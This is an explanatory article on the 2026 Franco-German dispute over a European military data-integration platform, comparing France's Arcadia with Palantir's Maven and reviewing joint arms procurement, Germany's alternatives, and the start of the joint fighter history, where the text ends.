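# The Franco-German dispute over European military AI and the record of earlier joint arms programmes

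## Battlefield data software and how France and Germany buy arms together

A data-integration platform is software that merges reports from many sensors and databases into one picture for military commanders. The best known is the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US armed forces and NATO use. In July 2026 France and Germany agreed to examine a shared European alternative. The obvious candidate was Arcadia, the French armed forces' own AI-supported command platform, but in September the news site Politico reported on German notes expressing caution about it. According to TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*, the worry in Berlin was that Germany would exchange reliance on an American company for reliance on a French one, and weaken its efforts to build its own platform.

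France and Germany have tried to develop tanks, aircraft, helicopters, missiles and satellites together since the late 1950s. In many of those programmes they quarrelled over who should lead and whose factories should get the work. They are now bargaining over software in a similar way, and what they can bargain over depends on how the software works.

### Three reports of one vehicle

Suppose a drone photographs a vehicle on a road at 10:00:30. A ground radar has been tracking something on the same road. At 10:02 a soldier reports an armoured vehicle heading north near a bridge. The commander needs to know whether this is one vehicle, two or three.

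The reports arrive in different forms. The drone sends video along with the camera's position and angle, the radar sends a track (a series of positions with a speed and a heading), and the soldier sends a sentence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that many military sensors use custom data formats that are hard to combine. Analysts used to work from several disconnected systems, and sometimes from paper printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, estimated that his people spent 97 percent of their time assembling the data and 3 percent analysing it. Those figures are an impression rather than a measurement, but they explain why armies pay so much for software that assembles data.

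The platform therefore begins by turning the reports into structured data. An image-recognition model finds the vehicle in the drone video, draws a box around it and labels it. Another program extracts the type, place and time from the soldier's sentence. The software then aligns the reports and decides which belong together. Engineers often describe this work with a model that the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence body, first drew up for military use. *Data Sensor Fusion In Digital Twin Technology* (2025), a paper on household sensors, summarises the model as five levels, from raw inputs, through alignment and matching, to the relations between an object and its surroundings.

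In an invented example of the matching step, the radar last measured its vehicle at ten o'clock, moving north at 10 metres per second. The software projects that track forward by thirty seconds, or 300 metres, before comparing it with the photograph. The two positions are then 70 metres apart. If the drone's typical error is 20 metres and the radar's is 60, two sightings of the same vehicle would typically differ by √(20² + 60²), or about 63 metres. The actual gap is 1.1 times that, so a match is plausible. A second radar track 400 metres from the photographed position gives a ratio above 6, and the software rejects it.

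The merged position is closer to the drone's measurement because the drone is more accurate than the radar. If the software weights each measurement by the inverse of its squared error, the drone's counts nine times as much as the radar's, and the combined estimate is 7 metres from the drone's, with a typical error of about 19 metres. The soldier's report is vaguer, so the software calculates where the vehicle should be ninety seconds after the photograph, 900 metres further up the road, and checks whether there is a bridge nearby. It then counts "armoured" and "heading north" as evidence for or against the match.

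Real traffic is more complicated than this. *NavEYE* (2026), a paper on the same problem in ship navigation, distinguishes methods that calculate the probability of a common source from methods that score similarity by distance, bearing, speed and course. Neural networks can capture subtler patterns, but they need labelled examples and more computing power than a ship can easily supply. If the software wrongly merges two vehicles, an enemy tank disappears from the map, and if it attaches a tank's radar track to a photograph of a bus, the bus is marked as a target.

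Once the platform has combined the three reports into one vehicle, it has to store that vehicle in some structure. Palantir's *Core concepts*, part of the documentation for its general data platform, Foundry, describes one. An object type defines a kind of entity or event, properties define its characteristics, link types define how objects relate, and action types define how users may change them. In a scheme like this, the vehicle is an object with a position, a speed and a type. Links connect it to the three reports and perhaps to an enemy unit. Actions let an officer with the right clearance correct its type or nominate it for attack.

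The vehicle then appears on a shared map. In the public demonstrations of Maven that CSIS describes, a user selects a detected target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the available weapons, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study of Maven's development, lists the steps required between detection and firing: soldiers identify and locate the target, filter out what they may not lawfully attack, set priorities and assign a firing unit, with approval from the chain of command. Some of these steps are being automated. Palantir representatives told Rozouvan (*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*) that a person can approve a target while the software makes the remaining connections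 from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave that approval from a phone or tablet.

### Maven and NATO's purchase of it

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to military users. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir stepped in soon afterwards. The Maven Smart System took shape in a series of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco reports that in these exercises the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than two thousand staff. This compares exercises with a war, and she drew on interviews with the soldiers and contractors who had built the system. The comparison also concerns efficiency and doesn't show how often the chosen targets were the right ones. The same caution applies to the 2026 war with Iran, when Maven helped US forces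 strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says was ten times what had been possible before.

The US military has committed itself to Maven, whatever the system's error rate. A Pentagon memo of March 2026 made Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget. By September all US combatant commands were using it, and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

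NATO bought its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the announcement by the alliance's communications agency, the procurement took six months from stating the requirement to buying the system and was among the fastest in NATO's history. One reason for the speed was the lack of competition. A spokesperson for SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, told Janes that the allies had agreed to buy from Palantir alone and that nine member states were already using Maven. The announcement gave no price. The $480 million figure often cited in reports about Maven is for a 2024 US Army contract, as AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* makes clear.

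The system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and the alliance's security board cleared it for the classified network, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It can run AI models from other companies, including France's Mistral. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the NATO task force for Maven, told AFCEA's conference in June that his team had connected 15 existing systems in less than a year and that NATO personnel had built almost 50 applications on the platform. French, German, Finnish and British companies have also connected products to it. Much of what runs on NATO's Maven is therefore European, though it all depends on Palantir's underlying platform.

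Senior officers think that Europe has nothing to match Maven. General Alexus Grynkewich, the American who commands NATO's forces in Europe, said that he had yet to find anything else that combines such diverse data and makes sense of it so flexibly. His command bought Maven, so he is not a neutral judge. The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters report of November 2026, adds that other officials think no European product equals Palantir's in scale, deployment and operational experience. Rommen's *NATO drills* quotes General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of staff of the French Army, who was promoting Arcadia. Justel said European partners had told him that they went with Maven because they had no choice, and that they would take a European system if one existed. The two generals agree that Europe has no equivalent now, but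 differ over how long that will last.

European governments have taken different approaches to Palantir. Poland signed a contract for the company's Maven software in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*), but the Netherlands wants a full alternative to Palantir within two years, and Denmark is looking for local replacements (Desmarais, 2026, *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements*).

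### Where a supplier can hold control

Most of the public argument has been about whether Palantir or the US government could switch off Maven, NATO's AI system. In October 2026 Ukraine accused Washington of slowing Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite network, and Europeans asked whether the same could happen to Maven. *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (Fox and Lion, 2026) reports that Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, answered that neither his company nor the US government could switch Maven off.

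Whether a supplier can cut off a platform depends first on hosting, meaning whose computers it runs on and who administers them. If the data behind an army's map is stored only in a data centre that the supplier runs, the supplier can cut off the map. Doing so is much harder if the army runs the servers on its own closed network. Hosting also affects who might read the data. A Swiss army report warned that US government bodies, including intelligence services, could gain access to military data that Switzerland shared with Palantir, according to TechRepublic's *UK Government Urged to Review Palantir Contracts After Swiss Security Report* (2025). Palantir told the Morning Star that there was "no truth to it whatsoever".

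An army can own the servers and still depend on the supplier for updates. When soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that a recognition algorithm worked less well when the weather changed, they told the developers, who improved it. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback. Mosley's assurance does not cover the loss of those developers. Even if nobody switched the platform off, the labels on the drone video would get worse month by month as the enemy repainted its vehicles or fielded new types.

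The army could solve this by doing the work itself, but it would need the source code, the legal right to change it and engineers who understand it. Permission only to read the code would help much less. In Germany, part of the criticism of Palantir is that customers cannot see how its software works. *Europe's answer to Palantir?* (Koschyk and Joslyn, 2026) cites the cybersecurity expert Dennis-Kenji Kipker on the software's "black box" design. The Pentagon is less worried, and Stanley told the September conference that he would rather pay for a licence than own software and have to develop it.

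That preference has already caused trouble for the Pentagon. Maven's language functions had run on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms that would have permitted any lawful use of Claude, because it wanted to keep its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, conceded that he could not simply switch to other models, because integrating each one into classified systems takes a lot of work. In CSIS's account, the Pentagon was stuck for a time with a single supplier, even though it had enormous leverage and the company was subject to American law. A European ministry dealing with a foreign firm would be in a weaker position.

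The data model ties a customer to its supplier less visibly. An army that changes supplier can probably export a list of vehicles and coordinates. The definitions of objects, the links between them, the access rules and the approval steps are harder to move, because their meaning depends on the supplier's software. If NATO replaced Maven, someone would have to rebuild every application its staff had added. This dependence grows as a platform succeeds, and it would do so on a French platform too.

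German officers have been bluntest about access for company staff. Complex software usually comes with company engineers who configure and repair it and may see live data as they work. Thomas Daum, who heads Germany's military cyber force, said in 2026 that it was "simply inconceivable at the moment" to give industry staff access to the national database. Desmarais quotes him in connection with Palantir, but his statement doesn't specify a nationality, so read literally it also rules out access for French engineers.

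A state that wants to control all of these points can build its own platform and pay the whole cost. If it shares the cost with a neighbour instead, the two must agree on who controls what. Derk Boswijk, the Dutch arms procurement minister, told Reuters that Europe has plenty of knowledge about AI and decision-making but that it is "very fragmented". European states have usually responded to fragmentation with joint arms programmes.

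### How a joint programme divides work and authority

In a joint programme, two or more governments share the cost of developing a weapon and usually commit to buying a certain number. This spreads the development cost over more units, but each government gives up some freedom over the design and has to explain to its taxpayers why the money is going abroad.

Workshare is the portion of a programme's paid work that goes to each country's industry. Fair return (*juste retour*) is the rule that this portion should match what the country pays or orders. Suppose France orders 60 aircraft and Germany 40, at a total cost of 10 billion euros. French firms get work worth 6 billion and German firms get 4 billion. If Germany then cuts its order to 20, its share of the orders falls from 40 to 25 percent. But German factories have already hired and equipped themselves for a 40 percent share, so some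 firms will lose work that a government promised them.

A deeper weakness of the rule is that it counts money, and partners can earn equal sums while gaining very unequal knowledge. One partner may earn its half by designing the flight controls while the other earns the same amount by making doors and fuel tanks. Only the first can then build the next aircraft alone, so governments fight over particular work packages even when nobody disputes the percentages. The member states of OCCAR, the European agency that manages several joint programmes, agreed in its founding convention to stop calculating returns programme by programme and to aim for a balance over many programmes and years. That would ease the problem if governments trusted each other to make up any shortfall later, but they have found it hard to stop calculating returns on each programme.

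The lead nation is the country whose procurement agency manages the programme and signs contracts for the others. If the partners cannot agree on a lead nation, they may give the job to a joint agency such as OCCAR. The prime contractor is the company that signs the main contract and directs the subcontractors. Governments sometimes avoid choosing a prime contractor by having the rival firms form a joint company, but the firms may then continue their rivalry inside it.

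Design authority is the right to make the final technical decisions on a system. It need not go to the firm with the largest share of the work, so a firm with half may need permission to change even a minor part if a partner with a third holds it. In the example of the vehicle on the road, the firm with design authority would have the final say on how the data model defines a vehicle, which sensors can connect and when troops receive a new version.

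Finally, the partners must settle who owns the technical knowledge. Contracts commonly separate what a company brings to the programme from what it creates with the programme's money. A company will guard the former closely, since it may represent decades of its own investment and the other company is a competitor. The other government will reply that it cannot repair or modify a weapon whose essential parts are secret. The dispute over source code is a newer version of this argument. Partners also need to agree on arms exports, because a country whose components are inside the weapon may be able to stop its sale.

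### Two ways of buying

France and Germany organise arms procurement differently. In France, the defence procurement agency, the DGA, has the central role. It employs its own engineers and test staff, turns military needs into specifications, negotiates with industry and supports exports. It also judges which skills French companies must keep. The French parliament votes on multi-year military spending plans and annual budgets, but individual arms contracts do not need its approval. The DGA has a similar role in Arcadia. Its deputy head, Alexandre Lahousse, told Reuters that the platform would have several suppliers and that the agency planned to award at least some of the contracts by the end of 2026.

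The French state also owns shares in Safran, Thales and Airbus, which Rommen names, along with Mistral AI, among the companies that helped to develop Arcadia. When the DGA defends a French company's role, it may be speaking for the state as customer, export regulator and shareholder at once. The German state owns shares in defence companies too, notably Airbus and the sensor maker Hensoldt, but private owners have traditionally dominated Germany's arms industry, and the state has directed it less closely.

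Germany's counterpart to the DGA is the BAAINBw, a civilian authority in Koblenz that buys and maintains equipment for the armed forces. Procurement rules allow losing bidders to challenge its decisions. It has much less say than the DGA over the shape of the industry, and it cannot commit large sums on its own. Before signing any contract above a set value, the government must submit it to the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The committee can attach conditions or release the money in stages, so members of parliament can still hold up a joint programme after a German minister has agreed to it. To the French government, this can look like Germany reopening a settled deal, but the committee uses the review to ask what German forces and companies will get for the money.

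The two states might have avoided some of this bargaining if their arms companies had merged across borders. A large proposed merger between EADS (now Airbus) and Britain's BAE Systems failed in 2012. Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *Europe at the Deftech Crossroads*, a memo for the French institute Ifri, blame the failure on disagreement among governments about governance, public ownership and sovereignty. The European arms industry then had to integrate through joint programmes and joint ventures, so the partners renegotiate the division of work each time.

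The same memo contrasts this programme-driven model of firm contracts, fixed milestones and long cycles with the product-driven approach of newer defence companies, which build products with their own money and then sell them. NATO could buy Maven in six months because Maven already existed. The American way of developing it would also be hard to copy under fair return. Probasco counted at least 21 software and AI companies in the work, and perhaps as many as 70. The contractor ECS Federal brought them in and at various times removed some. In a Franco-German programme with agreed shares, replacing a weak German supplier with a better French one would change the split that the two governments had signed.

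## The 2026 dispute over Arcadia

Arcadia grew out of Artemis, a project that the French Armed Forces Ministry started in 2022 to process very large amounts of defence data with AI. Much of what outsiders know about Arcadia comes from a briefing by General Patrick Justel on 4 June 2026, days before a NATO exercise in which France had entered the system. The fullest account is *Francia pondrá a prueba su propio sistema de mando*, an article from the trade site C4ISRNET reposted by UNDEF, an Argentine university. Justel said the army, the general staff and the ministry's digital commission had been working on an answer to Maven, and that the army was developing some uses of Arcadia on its own and others with industry. The project's industrial partners were Mistral AI, Thales, Airbus and Safran.AI, which makes software that recognises objects in images.

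The army has also developed a language model for staff officers, called Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff. Berthier summarises information, retrieves operational data and helps officers draft possible courses of action, but the commander decides. Justel presented it as part of the army's wider work on AI for command, not as the software underlying Arcadia.

### A mesh of servers

According to the French account, Arcadia differs from Maven most in where it stores data. Justel described Maven as centralised and Arcadia as "highly decentralized", with every command post connected to servers in the field and those servers connected to one another in a mesh. If an attack or a lost connection disables part of the network, the rest can keep working. He also thought such a system was easier to set up. The army already has a network of data hubs and is buying more.

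Suppose a division headquarters and two brigades each have a server. If the brigades can exchange data only through the division, a missile that destroys the division's server cuts them off from each other. In a mesh, the brigades also have a direct link, so they can keep sharing data. If that link fails too, each brigade still has its own copy of the map as it stood when the link failed.

The copies can then differ. Suppose the brigades lose contact at 10:15. At 10:20 the northern brigade's drone films the armoured vehicle burning, and an operator marks it as destroyed. At 10:25 an officer in the southern brigade, who cannot know this, updates the vehicle's expected position and nominates it for attack. When the link returns, the two servers hold different versions of the same object. A simple rule that keeps the latest change would list the vehicle as active again, and the artillery would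 fire on a wreck. The programmers need rules that take into account what each change was based on. Any army that joins the mesh has to accept those rules or negotiate over them.

The French army tried Arcadia in Dacian Fall, an exercise in Romania, and in Orion 26 in France. It then entered the system in NATO's Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise, which ran in Poland from 8 to 26 June and tests whether national systems can exchange data. The exercise can show that a French command post and a Polish one see the same vehicle, but it is a poor test of whether Arcadia identifies vehicles correctly or helps a commander decide faster.

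Justel promoted Arcadia's interoperability, saying that France had designed it to comply with Federated Mission Networking (FMN), NATO's standards for connecting national networks, and that Maven had not integrated those standards. Palantir replied that Maven was "compliant with the principles of FMN" and that it was working with NATO towards certification. A spokesperson for SHAPE also said that Maven allowed interoperability. The claims about the two systems differ less than they appear to, since neither amounts to certification. Palantir added that it would welcome integration with Arcadia.

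Justel's other criticism is harder to check. He said that NATO's Maven has different databases and functions from the American version and "certainly not the same performance". If he is right, Maven's record in American operations is weaker evidence for European buyers than it looks.

Despite these trials, the French state had not yet chosen the companies that would build Arcadia for service. *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026), an October article in the French business newsletter La Lettre, described a programme worth several billion euros with its contracts still open. Thales had built a contender in five months and planned to bid for every layer of the platform. Its rivals included ChapsVision, a French data-analysis company, and Systematic, a Danish maker of command software. The armed forces were keen to open the programme up before the DGA's first awards, planned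 by the end of the year. The ministry showed Arcadia to the press on 29 September, but Lausson (2026), in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*, reports that it will not enter service before the end of 2027. French officers are therefore offering their allies a prototype whose eventual suppliers are still competing.

### Germany turns Palantir down

In April Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the German military's cyber command, had already ruled out buying the American product, Maven, for now, according to The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026), a Reuters report. The armed forces, the Bundeswehr, also excluded Palantir from the procurement of their defence cloud. Daum objected to access for company staff but acknowledged that Maven's functions interested him. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told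 the newspaper Bild that the German debate amounted to "conversations about witchcraft".

The refusal was worded as provisional, but it was still in place in October, when Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Palantir versichert Europa* that the Bundeswehr was doing without the software. Germany therefore needed a platform from elsewhere, and the French were already offering theirs to allies.

### The clause agreed at Nörvenich

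President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz met on 17 July at Nörvenich, a German air base to which France had that day deployed Rafale aircraft from its nuclear forces. The conclusions of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) cover subjects from nuclear strategy to Lebanon. Item (h), a single sentence, covers battlefield data. "To foster data sovereignty", the two countries "will examine the development of a European sovereign digital backbone". They will consider security, AI and cloud technology from both countries, and the sentence gives Arcadia as an example, alongside "comparable German solutions".

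Press reports made this sound like a decision. The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* describes Arcadia as the model and the starting point. The governments' wording supports neither the pledge in that headline nor this description of Arcadia. It commits them only to an examination, which could end with a recommendation to build nothing, and it lists Arcadia after "e.g.", as one example of what they will examine. It also describes unnamed German solutions as "comparable" to Arcadia, although eight weeks later Daum was still only hoping for a prototype.

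The document uses stronger verbs for other projects. On air combat, it says the two states "will define" a European standard so that fighters and drones can exchange data, and it describes the standard's architecture. The item on the MGCS tank programme includes a research programme that is to end in a proof of concept. The governments also promise to continue implementing JEWEL, an early-warning initiative. Item (h), however, specifies no product, date, budget or responsible agency. The most likely reason is that the governments had agreed on the aim but had not yet discussed whose system would serve it.

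"Backbone" is also vague. TNW later described it as a system that would combine satellite, drone, radar and signals intelligence into one picture for commanders, which would make it a data-integration platform like Maven. The clause is less specific, and the word could equally mean a shared layer of cloud services and security rules on which each army runs its own command software. In that case, France could keep Arcadia, Germany could build its platform, and both governments could still say they had carried out the declaration.

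The same document contains a model for this a few lines earlier. France promotes IRIS², a European satellite constellation, while Germany plans a national one. The two governments agreed to explore how to federate their space systems "while protecting national sovereignty and services", meaning that each would keep its own satellites and they would work on connecting them. German officials later described their preferred relation to Arcadia in much the same way.

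The declaration did set up one possible channel for the examination. The German state secretary for armament and innovation and the head of the DGA will meet regularly, with the two countries taking turns as host. RSIS (2026), a commentary from an international affairs school in Singapore, notes that the DGA's head, Patrick Pailloux, used to run France's national cybersecurity agency. It also argues that France hopes to become an alternative supplier of military AI for countries caught between the United States and China. That ambition gives German officials a reason to ask whether France is offering them a partnership or treating them as its first export customer.

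### The German notes of September

Politico reported on 3 September that it had seen internal German government notes about Arcadia. According to TNW's summary of that report, German officials wrote that any German involvement in Arcadia "must not undermine national efforts" to create a sovereign German platform. They did not propose a boycott, and they accepted that Germany would have to share information with the French system so that anything Germany built later could work alongside Arcadia.

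In their main complaint, the officials wrote that the data and technology behind Arcadia come exclusively from French defence companies, and they named Mistral, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. This is nearly right as a description of the development work so far, but Airbus is not simply French. The German state owns shares in it, and its defence division has its headquarters near Munich. The officials may have meant the Airbus units in France.

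The complaint is weaker as a prediction, because the contracts were still open and a Danish firm was competing for them. The French army is also willing to buy foreign command software. Joint Forces' *French 3rd Division Buys Systematic SitaWare Headquarters* (2026), a press release from Systematic, describes a wider French rollout of the Danish company's command system. German officials could fairly reply that a Danish supplier would still work to French instructions. They wanted to avoid a system whose important decisions are taken in Paris, and using more varied suppliers would not change that by itself.

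The notes record what officials told their superiors, not government policy. Another note listed Arcadia on the agenda for talks the following week between Merz and his defence minister, Boris Pistorius. The German defence ministry declined to comment on the report, and the French ministry did not answer Politico's request.

The French government argues for Arcadia mainly as a way to avoid dependence on the United States, a goal German officials could share without wanting Arcadia. Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, told the French Senate in June that her ministry fully backed Arcadia as a sovereign command system that would meet NATO standards. Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) reports that in October the chief of the defence staff said control of data would be central to sovereignty and that France could rely on neither China nor the United States for it.

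Justel's case for an open architecture is more relevant to Germany. He said France wanted any manufacturer to be able to plug into Arcadia and everyone to be able to share the data, unlike the old practice in which one manufacturer receives the whole system, keeps it closed and owns the data. If France builds Arcadia this way, no single company could lock users in. But someone would still have to publish the interfaces, test whatever a company wants to plug in, and decide when the interfaces change, and under the present arrangements that would be the French state. An open architecture protects a government from its suppliers, but Germany would also want protection from the French government.

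The mesh partly provides it. German command posts could hold their own servers and data, so nobody in Paris could shut down their systems by closing a data centre. The French therefore have a good answer on hosting, but updates, source code and the definition of objects in the data model remain unresolved. On these, a German user of Arcadia would need French consent unless a treaty or contract gave it its own rights.

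Dependence on France also may not be as dangerous as dependence on the United States. France and Germany share EU law, a border and many military commitments, and France would lose a great deal by cutting off German troops in a war. Ordinary disagreements are a more realistic worry. France might, for example, put its own requests for changes first or object to a sale to a third country. French politics could also change. France elects a new president in the spring of 2027, before Arcadia is due to enter service, and German planners are considering software that they would use for decades.

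### The Commission's refusal

France also wanted the European Commission to recognise Arcadia as a European Defence Project of Common Interest. EDIP, the EU's defence industry programme, created this status for projects that several member states pursue together. According to TNW's account of the German notes, the Commission had initially earmarked €3.3 million in grants. It then concluded that Arcadia did not meet the criteria, and France tried unsuccessfully to keep the money. The officials added that France in particular had criticised the decision, "as expected".

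So the formal ground for the refusal was eligibility. La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026) reports that the project seemed too "franco-français" for the time being, whereas the successful projects brought together about ten companies from several countries. Immaturity may also have played a part, because the Commission left room for a new application once the project had developed further. The two difficulties are connected, since France cannot easily show that Arcadia's suppliers come from several countries until it has chosen them.

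The €3.3 million grant hardly matters, since it would cover only a third of one percent of Arcadia's cost even if that were one billion euros, and La Lettre puts it at several billion. France presumably cared more about the status, which would have let it present Arcadia to other governments as a European project with the Commission's approval. The refusal also somewhat improves Germany's bargaining position, because a new application would look much stronger with a large partner and Germany can ask for something in return for its signature.

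### Thirty offers and a prototype

Germany gave a timetable for its own plan a week after the notes became public. Daum told the business daily Handelsblatt that the Bundeswehr was evaluating 30 AI tools for speeding up battlefield decisions, in an interview that Reuters summarised on 10 September. He said he was "optimistic that we will have a prototype in the second quarter of 2027" and expected full implementation in 2028.

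The Reuters summary and other reports, including *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026), mention an introduction from 2027. These dates are consistent if the introduction is gradual. Daum hoped the prototype would arrive between April and June 2027, about seven to ten months after the interview, but no company had yet signed a contract to deliver one by then. Some units could start using an early version later that year, and the rest of the force would follow in 2028.

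The German report also calls the review a *Markterkundung*, a market survey. Procurement offices carry out these surveys before a tender to learn what industry can offer, not to choose a winner. The German business site Xpert.Digital described an earlier, more advanced plan, in which the Bundeswehr had selected three European firms, including Almato of Stuttgart, for tests in summer 2026 and expected to decide on a contract by the end of the year. Either the search widened from three firms to 30 and the schedule slipped, or the two reports describe separate steps. Xpert.Digital is not a strong source, so I would put little weight on the difference.

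The French and German schedules are close, although the French project is further along. Arcadia will enter service at the end of 2027 at the earliest, and Germany hopes to have a prototype some months before that and a complete system in 2028. France's advantage is experience, because its soldiers have already used Arcadia in several exercises and its developers know what went wrong. This gives France a lead of perhaps a year if Germany keeps to its schedule, but military software is often late, and Germany has more left to develop.

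The Next Web's *Germany is evaluating 30 AI tools for its military*, a commentary on Daum's plan, argues that the difficult part will come after the selection, when the surviving tools must work together. One company may be good at finding vehicles in drone video and another at matching radar tracks, but both must use the same definition of a vehicle. Someone in Germany will have to write that definition and make the companies follow it. Otherwise the Bundeswehr could reach 2028 with several capable tools and no common picture, which would revive the case for buying Maven. The commentary also says Germany received 90 percent of Europe's defence technology funding last year. Even if that figure is too high, many German companies and their investors have reason to want a national platform.

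### A French company on the German list

Most of the 30 tools come from German companies, but ChapsVision is among the few foreign candidates. France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, announced in June that it was replacing Palantir with ChapsVision's ArgonOS, six months after renewing the American company's contract. The Next Web reported in July that the DGSI's German counterpart, the BfV, had chosen ChapsVision for the same role.

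The BfV's choice suggests that German officials do not object to French software as such, since a domestic intelligence agency handles some of the most sensitive data a state has, and a supplier's engineers might see it. This evidence is limited because the BfV answers to the interior ministry, which can judge risks differently from the defence ministry, and because software for investigating suspects does not have to connect with allied artillery. ChapsVision's inclusion in the military survey is weaker evidence, because an office surveying the market has little reason to turn a company away.

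The two cases also differ in who would be in charge. If Germany buys ArgonOS from ChapsVision, it signs the contract, sets the requirements and can replace the company when the contract ends. With Arcadia, Germany would join a programme that the French state directs, and would deal with the suppliers through the DGA. The BfV's decision suggests that German officials can accept a French supplier as long as they are the customer, although the notes, with their list of French companies, make the objection sound like one about nationality.

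ChapsVision is also bidding for work on Arcadia, so it could supply parts of both platforms. That would make the platforms easier to connect and weaken the case for describing them as rivals.

### November: Helsing, Ukraine and Rheinmetall

The German side gained a much more visible candidate on 11 November, when the Munich company Helsing, best known for its drones, presented Clarity in Berlin. Linnemann (2026), in *Clarity*, describes a platform that takes in any data a military unit can access, including sensor data, public sources and written reports. Specialised AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, look for enemy forces, installations and positions. They prepare the results for a person to check and then assemble the information a suitable weapon needs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’*, reports that hundreds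 of agents can run on the customer's own servers.

Helsing says that Clarity draws on more than one source, proposes a target only when its confidence is high, and requires an operator to confirm it. The software records the name of the person who made each decision. Linnemann points out that this leaves open how much responsibility falls on the operator. A record of who made the decision is useful after a mistake, but an operator who has to confirm hundreds of proposals an hour may be unable to prevent one.

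Helsing's sales pitch for Clarity resembles Arcadia's. The company promises European development, customer control, NATO standards and connections to any manufacturer's weapons. Stenlund (2026), in *Helsing utmanar Palantir med nytt militärsystem*, writes that Helsing has reportedly tested the platform in Ukraine. The Munich Eye's *Helsing unveils AI platform for military real-time analysis* cites unnamed reports that the Bundeswehr is testing it too. If confirmed, the Bundeswehr tests would matter a good deal, because the market survey is supposed to leave the choice open.

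A week before the launch, Helsing gave the source code of MissionOSBw, an operating system for military missions, to the German procurement office (BAAINBw), according to hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026). This bears more directly on sovereignty, although MissionOSBw is a different product and the terms for Clarity may differ. The handover shows that the office can obtain source code from a German supplier, and its staff will probably ask why they should accept less from a French one. For Arcadia, France would have to persuade several competing companies to open their code to a foreign government.

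On 18 November, hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr will ukrainisches Führungssystem DELTA testen* (2026) reported that Germany also wanted to develop DELTA, Ukraine's battle management system, further with Ukrainian partners and test it in the Bundeswehr. This is another reason to doubt that the German government insists on purely national software. DELTA has the advantage of having been used in a major war, and Germany, as one of Ukraine's main supporters, would not be the junior partner.

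At the end of the month it emerged that two more German companies, Rheinmetall and Deutsche Telekom, were developing a platform that combines satellite, mobile phone, drone, radar and camera data for operators of power stations, ports and hospitals. *Ein Palantir mit deutscher Adresse* (2026), a blog post about a report in the magazine WirtschaftsWoche, notes that nobody outside the companies has seen the product. Telekom is to sell it to civilian customers from the end of March 2027. Rheinmetall is concentrating on the military and says it already runs an early version for the Bundeswehr. By then the "comparable German solutions" in the July declaration could have referred to several products, but the German government had not said which it meant.

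### Leadership before there is a programme

In a joint programme, governments usually agree to build something together and then argue about who leads. France and Germany have not reached that stage with battlefield software, so it would be an exaggeration to call their dispute a fight over the leadership of a joint platform. There is no lead nation, no prime contractor and no workshare to divide, and a strict reading of the July clause leaves both governments free to walk away.

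France and Germany are arguing about which system to start from, a choice that can settle much of the leadership question in advance. If they began with Arcadia, the French definitions of a vehicle, a unit and an order would already be in the software. French companies would know the code, and the DGA would have written the contracts. Germany could negotiate a generous share of the remaining work and still find most of the technical decisions already made. By protecting its own platform, Germany keeps the option of negotiating later as an equal or not joining at all.

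The French reasonably object that a government that waits until it has an equivalent product will always have a reason to wait, and that more European armies are buying Maven in the meantime. Poland did so in November. If France and Germany each spend several years on a platform, they will pay twice for similar software and may still have to connect the two. German officials seem to accept that cost, at least for now, because data exchange would give them much of the military benefit of cooperation without a common programme.

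The DGA partly determines how long the choice stays open. Until it awards the main Arcadia contracts, it could still reserve a layer of the platform for a German company or give the BAAINBw a say in the interfaces. Once a French company holds the contract for the data model, Germany would have to pay for changes to the model, and the French army would have to agree to the delay.

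## Joint fighter aircraft, 1983 to 2026

France and Germany have twice set out to build a fighter together, and both times they argued over whether the French company Dassault should lead. The first attempt, which also included Britain, Italy and Spain, ended in August 1985, when France left and the other four went on to build the Eurofighter. The second, the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), began in 2017. The governments abandoned its fighter in June 2026, less than six weeks before they met at Nörvenich and agreed to look at Arcadia.

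### Nine and a half tonnes

*Eurofighter Typhoon Part 1* (Ritchie, 2025) is the most detailed account of the first attempt. It was written for the Royal Air Force's historical branch and draws on British defence ministry files. The officials who wrote those files were bargaining with the French at the time and were often furious with them, so the book's dates and figures are more reliable than its account of French motives.

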